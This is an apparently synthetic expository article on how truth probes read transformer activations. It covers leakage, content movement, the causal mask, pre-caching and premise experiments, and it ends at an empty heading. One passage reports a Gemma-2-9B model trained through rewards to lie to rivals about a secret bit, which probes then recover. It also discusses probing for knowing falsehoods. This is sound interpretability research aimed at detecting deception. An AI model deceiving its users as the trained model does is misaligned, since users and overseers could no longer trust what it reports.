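# Telling information movement from probe leakage when locating truth in language models

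## What it means for a probe to read another sentence's truth

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. It uses those numbers to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or, in many studies, whether a statement is true. A truth probe normally reads a token at the end of the statement it judges. Sometimes, though, a probe that reads a token in one sentence can predict whether a different sentence is true. The model may have carried information from the judged sentence to the token the probe reads. Or the probe may be using features that merely correlate with the answer, which requires no information from the judged sentence.

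### How information travels between tokens

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), gives each token a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds to every token's vector. Researchers call this running total the token's *residual stream*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

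Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the update in two steps. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector $x_i$ of token $i$ changes at layer $l$ as follows:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_V^{h} W_O^{h}$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

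The first line is attention. Each attention head $h$ takes the vectors of tokens $j$, transforms them with its matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, and adds a weighted mixture to the vector of token $i$. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The second line is a feed-forward network, whose only input is token $i$'s own vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this network applies the same transformation at each position independently. It can transform information already in a token's vector, but it cannot bring in information from another token.

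Attention is therefore the only channel between positions. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) write, "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." They also observe that which token a head reads from is determined separately from what it reads there. So if a head at the end of one sentence attends strongly to the end of an earlier one, its attention weights show where the information came from, but not whether it was a place name, a truth value or something else.

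The inner sum in the first equation stops at $i$ because of the *causal mask*, which lets a token take information only from itself and earlier tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the vector at position $t$ therefore depends only on the tokens up to $t$. Information can pass from an earlier sentence to a later one, directly or through tokens in between, but not from a later one to an earlier one. The mask also provides a check on probes. If a probe reads the end of the first sentence and predicts the truth of the second, it must be relying on some correlation in the dataset, because no information from the second sentence can have reached that point.

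### Linear probes and truth directions

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each dimension of the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property it has the form

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $x$ is the activation, $w$ a vector of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vector $w$ picks out a direction in activation space. If true statements lie further along it than false ones, it is a *truth direction*.

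There are two common ways to find such a direction. Logistic regression searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the labels of the training examples most probable, which means minimising

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big],$$

with $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and $0$ for a false one. The other method needs no search. It averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and subtracts:

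$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) centres the data and uses this difference of means, $\theta$, as a probe, $p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$. When the test data resemble the training data, it corrects for the spread of the activations by using $\sigma\big((\Sigma^{-1}\theta)\cdot x\big)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes.

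Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions even when both classify well. Suppose the model also represents another feature, unrelated to truth in the dataset, along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression will tilt $w$ away from that feature to separate the classes more cleanly. The difference of means won't tilt, because the feature averages out. A feature that correlates with the label can bias either method.

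Marks and Tegmark studied LLaMA-2 models using deliberately simple statements, including a set built on the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." They acknowledge that, with such statements, truth cannot be distinguished from closely related properties like "commonly believed". "Truth direction" is a convenient name, but it means only a direction that separates true from false statements in some dataset.

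### Two sentences about cities

The following text, adapted from a prompt in the same paper, will serve as the running example:

> The city of Chicago is in Canada. The city of Hanoi is in Vietnam.

The first sentence is false and the second is true. A researcher builds thousands of two-sentence texts on this pattern, varying the cities and countries, and records the activation at each text's second full stop, the *reading position*. The researcher then trains a linear probe to predict from that activation whether the first sentence, the *target sentence*, is true. In this example, the probe does well on texts it was not trained on.

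Marks and Tegmark found that the vectors over a statement's last word and its closing full stop influenced whether the model labelled the statement true or false. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger result for GPT-2, a small older model. In its later layers, the experimenters could set the activations of nearly all tokens except full stops and question marks to zero, and the model still answered questions well. Zeroing only the full stops and question marks ruined performance. The pattern was less consistent in the DeepSeek and Gemma models they tested, so it does not hold for language models in general.

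At least five different things could be behind the probe's success.

| Explanation | What happens in the example | What the probe needs from the first sentence | Does the model use the first sentence's truth value at the second full stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second sentence predicts the label | True sentences mostly come paired with true ones, and the probe reads the truth of the Hanoi sentence | Nothing | There need be none to use |
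| The probe memorised its training items | The probe has learned that texts mentioning Hanoi carry the label "false", and the test texts resemble the training texts | Nothing | There need be none to use |
| Content moved | Attention brought "Chicago" and "Canada" to the second full stop, and the probe works out that they don't match | Its words or entities | There need be none to use |
| The truth value moved, unused | Attention brought "the first sentence is false" to the second full stop, and nothing afterwards depends on it | Its truth value | No |
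| The truth value moved, and the model uses it | As above, and later computation depends on it | Its truth value | Yes |

The first two rows are *leakage*, success that requires no information from the target sentence. A little algebra shows how easily it arises. Suppose the second full stop holds the Hanoi sentence's truth along a direction $s$ and the Chicago sentence's truth along a direction $t$, so that the activation is $x = y\,t + z\,s + \text{noise}$. Here $y$ and $z$ are 1 or 0 according to whether the first and second sentences are true, and the noise has nothing to do with either. The difference of means for a probe trained on the first sentence's label is then

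$$\theta = t + \big[P(z{=}1 \mid y{=}1) - P(z{=}1 \mid y{=}0)\big]\, s.$$

If the first sentence's truth never arrived, $t$ is zero. But if the two sentences agree in truth value in 80 per cent of the texts, and true and false are equally common, the bracketed term is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The "truth direction for the first sentence" is then just the truth direction for the second, and a probe that follows it perfectly scores 80 per cent on the first sentence's truth. In a *crossed design*, the truth values of the two sentences vary independently, so the bracketed term is zero and the second sentence's truth doesn't help a probe predict the first's.

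The correlation can arise unintentionally. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, study a toy setting in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. Text like this would produce leakage, but it would also make it useful for a model to track truth from one sentence to the next, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

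When two labels agree on every example, we cannot tell from the data which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this *perfect aliasing* and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are therefore always the same. Using a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time, Jayabahu trained probes for the true bit on ally conversations only and tested them on rival conversations. The probes had an AUROC of 0.006. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5, and these probes had the order almost exactly backwards, as one would expect if they were tracking the required answer. Probes trained on both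 kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples. In a city dataset where the two sentences in each pair were always both true or both false, "first sentence true" and "second sentence true" would be aliased in the same way.

Memorisation is a different failure because it can occur without any systematic link between the sentences. A vector with thousands of dimensions gives even a linear probe enough room to learn its training items individually. Testing on new items should expose this, but test items are sometimes near-copies of training items. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a dataset that stores each example as two near-copies with opposite labels. A random split put one copy in training and the other in the test set, and accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, far below chance.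 Splitting by example brought it to 0.56. The duplicates lowered the score because their labels were opposed. Near-copies with the *same* label would have raised it, and people are less likely to question a high score. One standard safeguard is to train the probe on random labels as well and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. The difference is known as *selectivity*.

*Content movement* is harder to dismiss, because relevant information has moved from one sentence to the other. There is direct evidence that full stops hold a good deal of earlier text. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. Across OPT, Phi and Llama models, it did best with determiners and punctuation, and much worse with nouns. The decoder is itself a copy of a language model, so part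 of its success is presumably good guessing, but guessing can hardly explain why it did better with punctuation than with nouns. The words "Chicago" and "Canada" may therefore well be recoverable at the second full stop, but that wouldn't show that the model has represented there that they don't belong together.

In a clean dataset, a *linear* probe can't work out whether a statement is true from the words alone. Take two cities, Chicago and Toronto, and two countries, the United States and Canada, and suppose the activation is a city part plus a country part. Any linear score is then a number for the city plus a number for the country. The scores of the two true statements (Chicago–United States, Toronto–Canada) add up to the same total as those of the two false ones, because both sums contain each city and each country once. So no threshold can put both true statements above both false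 ones. Jayabahu uses the same kind of argument to rule out one reading of the secret-bit probes.

Real datasets, however, don't contain every city with every country. If "Canada" appears mostly in false statements, the word alone is a useful cue. A non-linear probe doesn't need such gaps in the data, since it can match cities to countries itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is *computable from* an activation from one that is *encoded in* it, and warn that an expressive probe may show only that the property is computable.

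The table omits an in-between case. Attention might bring the two names to the second full stop, where a feed-forward network might then match them. The model would have computed the truth value, and a linear probe could read it, but only content would have moved between the sentences.

Even if the truth value itself moved between sentences, which is *truth movement*, the model may not use it afterward. According to Elhage and colleagues, information written to a residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, so a probe can pick up information the model doesn't use. For example, an attention head that copies several pieces of information at once from the end of the first sentence might copy the truth value along with something the model needs. Probe accuracy would look the same whether or not the model used the truth value.

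Showing that a model *uses* the information a probe reads takes an intervention. Experimenters can replace an activation with one from a different run (*activation patching*), or stop chosen tokens from attending to earlier ones (*attention knockout*), and see whether the output changes. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the two-sentence case by placing a premise before a hypothesis and applying truth probes to the hypothesis. When they moved the premise's representation along the truth direction, the hypothesis's representation shifted along the same direction, which suggests that the model uses the premise when it evaluates the hypothesis. But the probes also reacted to premises that had no bearing on the hypothesis, so a later sentence's activations can respond to an earlier sentence for reasons unrelated to truth.

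### Why "did anything move?" is too weak a question

Some information from the first sentence almost always reaches the second full stop, so the simpler question of whether any got there is not very useful.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for standard transformers with smooth components. Write $r(s)$ for the final-layer vector at the last token of a prompt $s$. If a model starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one

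$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s').$$

For two fixed prompts, the squared distance between their vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, which a random draw will miss. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. When the prompts differ at an earlier word, we can build such a setting by making an attention head attend from the last token directly to that word. The remaining step shows that training does not push the weights into the zero-volume set.

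Nikolaou and colleagues then compared 100,000 real prompts with one another, about five billion pairs in all, and found no two with the same vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair at the final layer was 0.620 apart, against a threshold of $10^{-6}$ for calling two vectors identical. It is less certain how large the margin is in practice. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no identical vectors, but reports that in the worst cases the distance between vectors can shrink substantially with longer contexts and with aggressive quantisation (storing a model's numbers at low precision). In the models that Nikolaou and colleagues quantised, however, the minimum distance increased.

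Because of the causal mask, the second full stop counts as the last token of everything before it, so the theorem applies directly to the city example. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the first sentence true and changes the vector at the second full stop. Replacing it with "Detroit" also changes the vector, even though the sentence stays false. A change in the activation therefore doesn't show that a truth value has moved to that token.

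If every text in a finite dataset has its own vector, some function of the vector gives the right label for every text, even if the model represents nothing about truth. A sufficiently flexible classifier could fit that function. Even when there is leakage, the reading position will contain traces of the first sentence, but the probe doesn't need them.

We can learn what information moved and whether the model uses it. A truth signal should flip when Toronto replaces Chicago and stay the same when Detroit does, whereas a signal that encodes city names should change both times. Whether later computation depends on the signal is a separate question, which can't be settled by probe accuracy, however high.

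The distinction matters for finding out which statement a model treats as false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as a knowing falsehood if the model believes at least one of its statements to be false. In much of the paper's data, the response is a short reply to a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and whether a "Yes" is a lie depends wholly on the earlier answer. A high score on that "Yes" suggests that something earlier was false but doesn't identify which statement. If the score comes from leakage, the probe may flag a statement that the model treats as true because nearby statements are false. If it comes from content movement, the probe is partly computing the truth value itself, and its result may not match the model's. A probe can also read the right sentence but the wrong property. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe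 What They Say?* (2026), which uses truth probes to study what models believe while playing a role, cautions that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth. And if the truth value is present but the model doesn't use it, editing it out of the activation won't change the model's behaviour.

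## Why a language model might carry truth from one sentence to the next

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and this training doesn't directly reward tracking truth. If a model carries the truth value of the Chicago sentence to a later token, either doing so lowered its prediction error during training or it is a by-product of something else that did. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that it could lower the error because true statements in natural text tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. They call this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*. For example, a writer who claims that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can give "flat" a higher probability.

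The idea builds on the persona hypothesis of *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), that models group the sources of their training text into more and less truthful characters with shared features, which can include style. Ravfogel and colleagues leave style out of their artificial data, so the only way to spot an unreliable text is to check its facts.

Their evidence that real text behaves this way is thin. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked whether each event mentioned was certain to have happened or certain not to have. About 2.1 per cent of the mentions were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false in 0.09 per cent of cases, about twice the 0.044 per cent expected if they were independent. But the labels apply to events, not statements. In "The board did not approve the merger", the approval counts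 as false even if the sentence is true. The figures show that events that did not happen cluster within articles, but not that false statements do.

### One prediction with numbers

Each training text in the toy world has four tokens, $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes, as in "Chicago, Canada, Hanoi, Vietnam". Every subject $x$ has a single correct attribute $g(x)$. With probability $\rho$ both attributes in a text are correct, and otherwise both are random draws from the full list. A single hidden bit $T$ determines which case applies to the whole text.

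Suppose there are 100 countries and $\rho = 0.8$. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair should expect "Vietnam" after "Hanoi" with probability

$$0.8 + \frac{0.2}{100} = 0.802,$$

and each other country with probability 0.002. A model that checks the first pair can do better. After "Chicago, Canada" it can be certain that the text is random, so "Vietnam" gets 0.01, the same as every other country. After "Chicago, United States" the text is almost certainly a true one, with probability $0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.01) \approx 0.998$, and "Vietnam" gets about the same. Averaged over all texts, the check cuts the loss on the last token from 2.03 bits to 1.35.

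Ravfogel and colleagues derive the general saving for a model that has access to $T$. As the number of attributes grows, it approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

That is 1 bit at $\rho = 0.5$, 0.72 bits at $\rho = 0.8$, and only 0.08 bits at $\rho = 0.99$. At $\rho = 1$ it is zero, because every text is true.

### How one attention layer can check a fact

The simplest version of their transformer has one attention layer, which gives equal weight to every token so far, and one learned matrix $W$. A normalisation step then divides the resulting vector by its length. Each subject and attribute has its own input axis $e$ and output axis $u$, and each attribute belongs to one subject (let Canada's be Toronto). After training, $W$ does roughly this:

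$$We_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad We_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y,$$

with all four coefficients positive. The $\beta_1$ term is the fact lookup: "Chicago" raises the score of "United States". The other terms subtract Chicago itself, add the subject that the attribute belongs to, and lower the attribute's score.

At "Hanoi", attention adds these contributions together. If the first pair was "Chicago, United States", they cancel, because Chicago and United States each appear once with a minus and once with a plus. If it was "Chicago, Canada", nothing cancels, and the sum is minus Chicago, plus Toronto, plus United States, minus Canada. With every coefficient equal to 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for the true pair and 4 for the false one.

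Normalisation lets a linear probe detect that difference in length. The vector at "Hanoi" also contains a component that marks the token's position and is the same in every text. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which is greater after a false pair, so this component ends up smaller than after a true one. The same division makes the prediction of the next token less confident. In the false case, "Vietnam" and the leftover "United States" have equal scores.

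Here only *content* moves to "Hanoi", where the model then computes the truth value. In four out of five training runs of a deeper, three-layer version, the first layer instead computed the truth value at the first attribute and the second layer copied it to the second subject, so the truth value itself moved. A probe at the second subject would succeed in both cases.

### Facts first, truth later

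When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the whole network, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and $\rho = 0.99$, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1, even after a false first pair. Truth became linearly readable at the second subject quite suddenly, after around 7,500 batches (about a million examples). At roughly the same time, that probability fell after false first pairs. This order makes sense, because a model can't compare a pair with a fact it hasn't learned. Truth encoding took longer to appear as $\rho$ rose, but it still appeared at $\rho = 0.999$.

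At $\rho = 1$ the result depends on whether the model can choose where to attend. With attention fixed to be uniform, the truth separation emerged as a by-product of the way the model learned its facts, even though training contained no false texts. With trainable attention, the model learned to attend to the current token, so information from the first pair no longer reached the second subject and no separation appeared. Real models learn where to attend, so the second result is more relevant here. It suggests that a model must benefit from using the earlier statement to keep doing so. Ravfogel and colleagues can explain this loss of attention at $\rho = 1$ mathematically, but not why attention to the first pair survives when $\rho$ is slightly lower.

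### Tests outside the toy world

The two phases also appeared in small transformers, with up to nine layers, trained on pairs of ordinary English sentences that were always either both true or both false. That correlation was built into the data, so models trained on natural text are a harder test.

The experimenters gave Llama-3-8B either true or false sentences, followed by a statement about which language someone speaks. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding a multiple of the truth direction to every token at layer 11 raised the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. Because that intervention changed every token at once, it doesn't show whether the model had carried a truth signal from the earlier sentences or only became more truthful about the last one.

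Ravfogel and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training, using statements preceded by wholly true or wholly false context. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of final words it completed correctly rose from 24 to 88 per cent, and the AUROC of a probe for the truth of the context rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two improvements were gradual and overlapped a lot, unlike the sharp phases of the toy model. The normalisation trick did not show up either, and the truth signal built up over many layers. They present their mechanism as one possibility among others.

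*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in longer tasks, too, models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that making the models larger doesn't fix this. One would expect this if models treat errors as a sign of more errors to come, but the experiments don't show that an internal truth signal is responsible.

Even if such a signal exists, it may not track truth. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false, then asked about claims that were true but surprising, or false but widely believed. One was that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, which is true but sounds false. During training, the models repeatedly switched between answering by what is true and answering by what sounds true. So at some checkpoints, a signal that seems to mark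 an earlier sentence as false could instead mark it as sounding odd.

### Stored for later, or left over?

If the truth of an earlier sentence is represented at a later token, it may be there because the model will use it at tokens further on, or because it helped with the prediction at that token. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call the first explanation *pre-caching* and the second *breadcrumbs*. With breadcrumbs, a feature the model computes for the present prediction also happens to be useful at later tokens.

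Their test relies on where the training signal comes from. Write $\theta_i$ for the model's weights as used at token $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the error in the prediction made at token $j$. The gradient that updates the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i + \sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big].$$

The second term rewards computation at token $i$ that helps later predictions. *Myopic training* removes this term, so the model can still read earlier tokens but is no longer trained to compute anything at them for later use. The extra error of a myopic model measures how much pre-caching improved predictions.

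Pre-caching accounted for nearly all of the normal model's advantage in an artificial task that required adding up sines of the ten preceding numbers. In one version, the normal model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. In language, most of the benefit of context survived without pre-caching. A small GPT-2 model reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version with no access to earlier tokens reached only 5.33. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, but these models started from normally trained checkpoints, so some of the gap may come from having to undo what they had already learned.

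Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every token, so a feature useful at one position can also appear at another where it does nothing. Rofin et al. traced how a model trained on the board game Othello learned to represent squares that had no bearing on the next legal move. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed, while direct reward for the next prediction had no detectable effect.

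Their results for language are mixed. Tiny models trained on children's stories did much worse under myopic training (a loss of 3.29 against 2.53), but learned simple syntax about as well. In Gemma 2, the features that mattered most for later tokens, relative to the next one, were less aligned with the directions a linear predictor used to guess upcoming words. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that such look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

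None of these experiments examined truth, but the toy model shows how the distinction applies. At "Hanoi", the truth of the first pair helps predict the next token, but at "Canada" it can't, since the next token is a random city. When a three-layer model computes truth at "Canada" and copies it forward, training can favor that step only because it helps the later prediction, so this is pre-caching. Truth also becomes readable at "Canada" in the one-layer model with fixed attention. Circuit sharing is the natural explanation there, because the model has no second layer to carry truth from "Canada" to later tokens.

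A full stop in ordinary text could hold a truth signal for any of these reasons, and probing can't distinguish between them. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) point out in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that a standard transformer uses one vector both to predict the next token and to store information for later ones. Using separate vectors for the two jobs lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, and also beat a control with the same extra computation but no separation. However, a signal that looks like preparation for later tokens doesn't have to be one. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme of a couplet at the line break in large models from three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information there.

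### The same correlation can fool a probe

The clustering that makes it useful for a model to carry truth forward also produces leakage. In the toy world, with 100 countries and $\rho = 0.8$, the two pairs agree in truth value in 99.6 per cent of texts. A probe at the fourth token, "Vietnam", could therefore predict whether the Chicago pair is correct almost perfectly by detecting whether the Hanoi pair is. It can't do this at the third token, because the second city is random whatever the value of $T$ and the causal mask hides the country that follows. Ravfogel and colleagues put their main probe at this third token, so the second pair's truth can't explain its success. The equivalent in the running example is to probe the second sentence at "The city of Hanoi is in", before the country appears, provided that the choice of city doesn't itself predict the label.

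In the toy world, $T$ belongs to the text as a whole, so to predict the last token well, a model needs only to register that the text is unreliable, not which statement showed this. A crossed design alone doesn't remove this complication. The Llama and Pythia tests can't rule out such a *general reliability signal* either, because the context in each was all true or all false.

There is some evidence that models carry forward more than a bare warning that something earlier was wrong. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that failed attempts in the context lowered the performance of 11 models on reasoning tasks by 10 to 20 per cent, and that the new errors resembled the old ones in structure. A bare warning wouldn't produce that resemblance. But a model could copy the form of an error without marking it as false, so the resemblance isn't evidence of a separate truth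 value for each sentence.

A general signal can still give a probe a respectable score. Suppose a text has three sentences, the first two are true or false independently and equally often, and the third full stop holds only how many of those two are false. A probe for the first sentence's truth will be right when that number is zero or two, which is half the time, and at chance when it is one. It will score 75 per cent without any leakage, and so will a probe for the second sentence. Only texts with exactly one false sentence among the first two reveal that the signal doesn't identify which sentence was false. Two-sentence texts can't reveal this, because with only one earlier sentence, "something earlier was false" and "the first sentence was false" mean the same thing.

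## Where probes find truth signals, token by token

Truth probes usually read a statement's last token because, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes, it can attend to all the earlier ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that this assumes too much about where the truth signal is, and they prefer to find its location. In "The city of Chicago is in Canada.", the model has everything it needs to judge the claim once it reaches "Canada". A probe at the full stop succeeds only if the model also carries the result one token further, and a probe placed later in the text depends on the model carrying it further still.

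### Letting the probe choose the token

Their method uses *multiple-instance learning*, in which labels apply to groups of items rather than individual items. Here, each group contains the activations for all the tokens in one statement. A "true" label means that at least one token in the group should carry a signal of truth, but it doesn't specify which one.

Training has two stages. The first fits a linear separator that raises the scores of the most informative tokens in true statements and lowers all others. The second scores every token in the true statements, takes the highest-scoring ones as positive examples and all other tokens as negative, and fits a linear classifier (a support vector machine) to individual tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one such probe for true statements, one for false statements, and one for statements that are neither, which they make from invented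 names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They use held-out statements to determine which scores are normal for each label, and the probes abstain when a score fits no label or more than one.

In examples from Llama-3-8B, these probes labelled nothing until the country appeared. The method partly guarantees this result, so it may not show where the model represents truth. In the second stage, a token can count as positive only if it belongs to the part of the statement that completes the claim, which the experimenters mark by hand. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", that part is "Latvia." The probes had to find this part of new statements without help, but they could have done so by recognising country names.

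The comparison with last-token training has a similar limitation. Across 16 models and three datasets, the new probe beat a support vector machine trained only on final tokens in 46 of 48 cases. But both probes scored every token, and the highest score determined the label, so a false alarm at "city" would still count against a probe that worked perfectly at the full stop. The result favours training on all tokens if the probe will have to score all of them, but it doesn't show that the full stop lacks the signal.

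### Confident labels before there is a claim

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the difference-of-means probe described earlier, which they trained at the final token and gave the same option to abstain. At layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, it separated true from false city statements well, but it also gave a confident "true" or "false" to most statements about invented places. When they ran it along whole statements, it confidently labelled tokens in phrases such as "The city of", which come before any claim is complete. In one example, a false statement appeared inside a longer text that ended with a question mark. The probe correctly labelled the statement "false" at its full stop, then switched to "true" at the question mark, with a score of 0.95.

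The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting earlier activations, so when every statement opens with "The city of", the activations on those words are the same whether the statement turns out to be true or false. The probe's labels there can't reflect truth, so its direction must respond to at least one other feature. If that feature also correlates with the label at the final token, the probe can score well without detecting truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that the probe relies on proxies or spurious correlations.

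This suggests leakage but doesn't prove it. The probe gains no accuracy at "The city of", because a score that is the same for every statement can't be used to tell true statements from false ones. The experimenters had also fitted the probe and set its rule for abstaining using only final tokens. A linear probe gives some score to any vector, including ones unlike its training data, so it could produce these scores at "city" and still detect truth correctly at the full stop.

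Training a separate probe at each position would be more informative. In the running example, a truth probe should perform at chance on "The city of Chicago is in", because the country has not appeared yet. If it does better than chance, the city names predict the label, and a probe at the full stop can use them too.

The opening words are more useful to probe in the second sentence. The earlier suggestion was to probe before the country appears, but at the second "The city of", the city hasn't appeared either, so any variation in the activation must have come from the first sentence through attention. That variation could still reflect the word "Canada" rather than the truth value.

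### Adding a premise

Schouten and colleagues ran the premise-and-hypothesis tests mentioned earlier on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning.

The first dataset, EntailmentBank, contains grade-school science questions. One text contains a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premise that December falls in New York's winter, and a proposed answer, in that order. Each premise and proposed answer comes in a frame that ends by calling it "correct" or "incorrect". The probe reads the full stop after that word in the proposed answer, which is the hypothesis. The second dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model can't see, so without a premise the model has no real grounds for judging the hypothesis.

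Write $h^+$ for the hypothesis called correct and $h^-$ for the same hypothesis called incorrect. The probability the probe assigns to the hypothesis combines both versions:

$$p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[1 - p(h^-) + p(h^+)\big].$$

If a premise raises the probe's output equally for both versions, the change cancels. What remains is a change that distinguishes the hypothesis from its denial. The *premise effect* is the change caused by adding a relevant premise $q^+$, stated as correct:

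$$PE = p(h; q^+) - p(h).$$

Two error scores then measure how much the output moves when it shouldn't:

$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q) - p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q') - p(h)|}{|PE|}.$$

Here $\tilde q$ is a corrupted premise, in which random characters replace the letters of every word, and $q'$ is an unrelated premise. A score of 0 means the irrelevant premise had no effect, and a score of 1 means it moved the output as far as the relevant premise did, in either direction.

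The results for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank were as follows. Each row uses the layer with the best accuracy. The last row uses only the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect", without a probe.

| Readout | Hypothesis follows from premise | Same, but text calls premise incorrect | Hypothesis contradicts premise | $E_1$ | $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
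| Logistic regression, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means, trained without premises | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Difference of means, trained with premises | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| The model's own answer | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

With no premise, the average probability was about 0.50 for every readout. With a relevant premise, the average for the logistic-regression probe trained without premises was 0.78 when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 0.24 when the premise contradicted it. These shifts probably overstate the premise's effect, because the 0.50 is an average over right and wrong answers. The probe had learned to tell these apart without a premise, so part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.24 was likely there already.

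The error scores for the same probe were close to 1, so a premise made of random characters changed its output about as much as a relevant one. Random characters have no truth value, so the change cannot have come from the premise's truth value. The output may have changed because the text was longer or because it was unlike the probe's training inputs, none of which had a premise. $E_2$ is a little harder to interpret on EntailmentBank because the unrelated premises there are distractors that a ranking had selected as possibly relevant and annotators had then left out. Some may have been slightly relevant to the answer.

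Training with premises roughly halved $E_1$ for logistic regression, which suggests that unfamiliar input was part of the problem. But the scores are ratios, and these probes also responded more strongly to relevant premises, so some of the improvement comes from a larger denominator. The model's own answers had error scores of 0.96 and 0.90, so the probes aren't the only source of error. Scores were not consistently lower for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one, and no layer seemed to give a probe that was accurate but unaffected by the premise.

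The column in which the text calls the premise incorrect is the most useful for separating truth from content, because the premise keeps all its content words and only its stated truth changes. On EntailmentBank, calling the premise incorrect lowered the first probe's output for entailed hypotheses from 0.78 to 0.59, as expected if the premise's stated truth mattered. On SNLI, the output of the same kind of probe rose from 0.67 when the text called the premise correct to 0.75 when the text called it incorrect. That looks more like a response to the premise's content than to whether the text affirmed it. SNLI hypotheses also contain statistical cues to their own labels, which Schouten and colleagues think affected the logistic-regression probe.

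### How context rotates and stretches a truth vector

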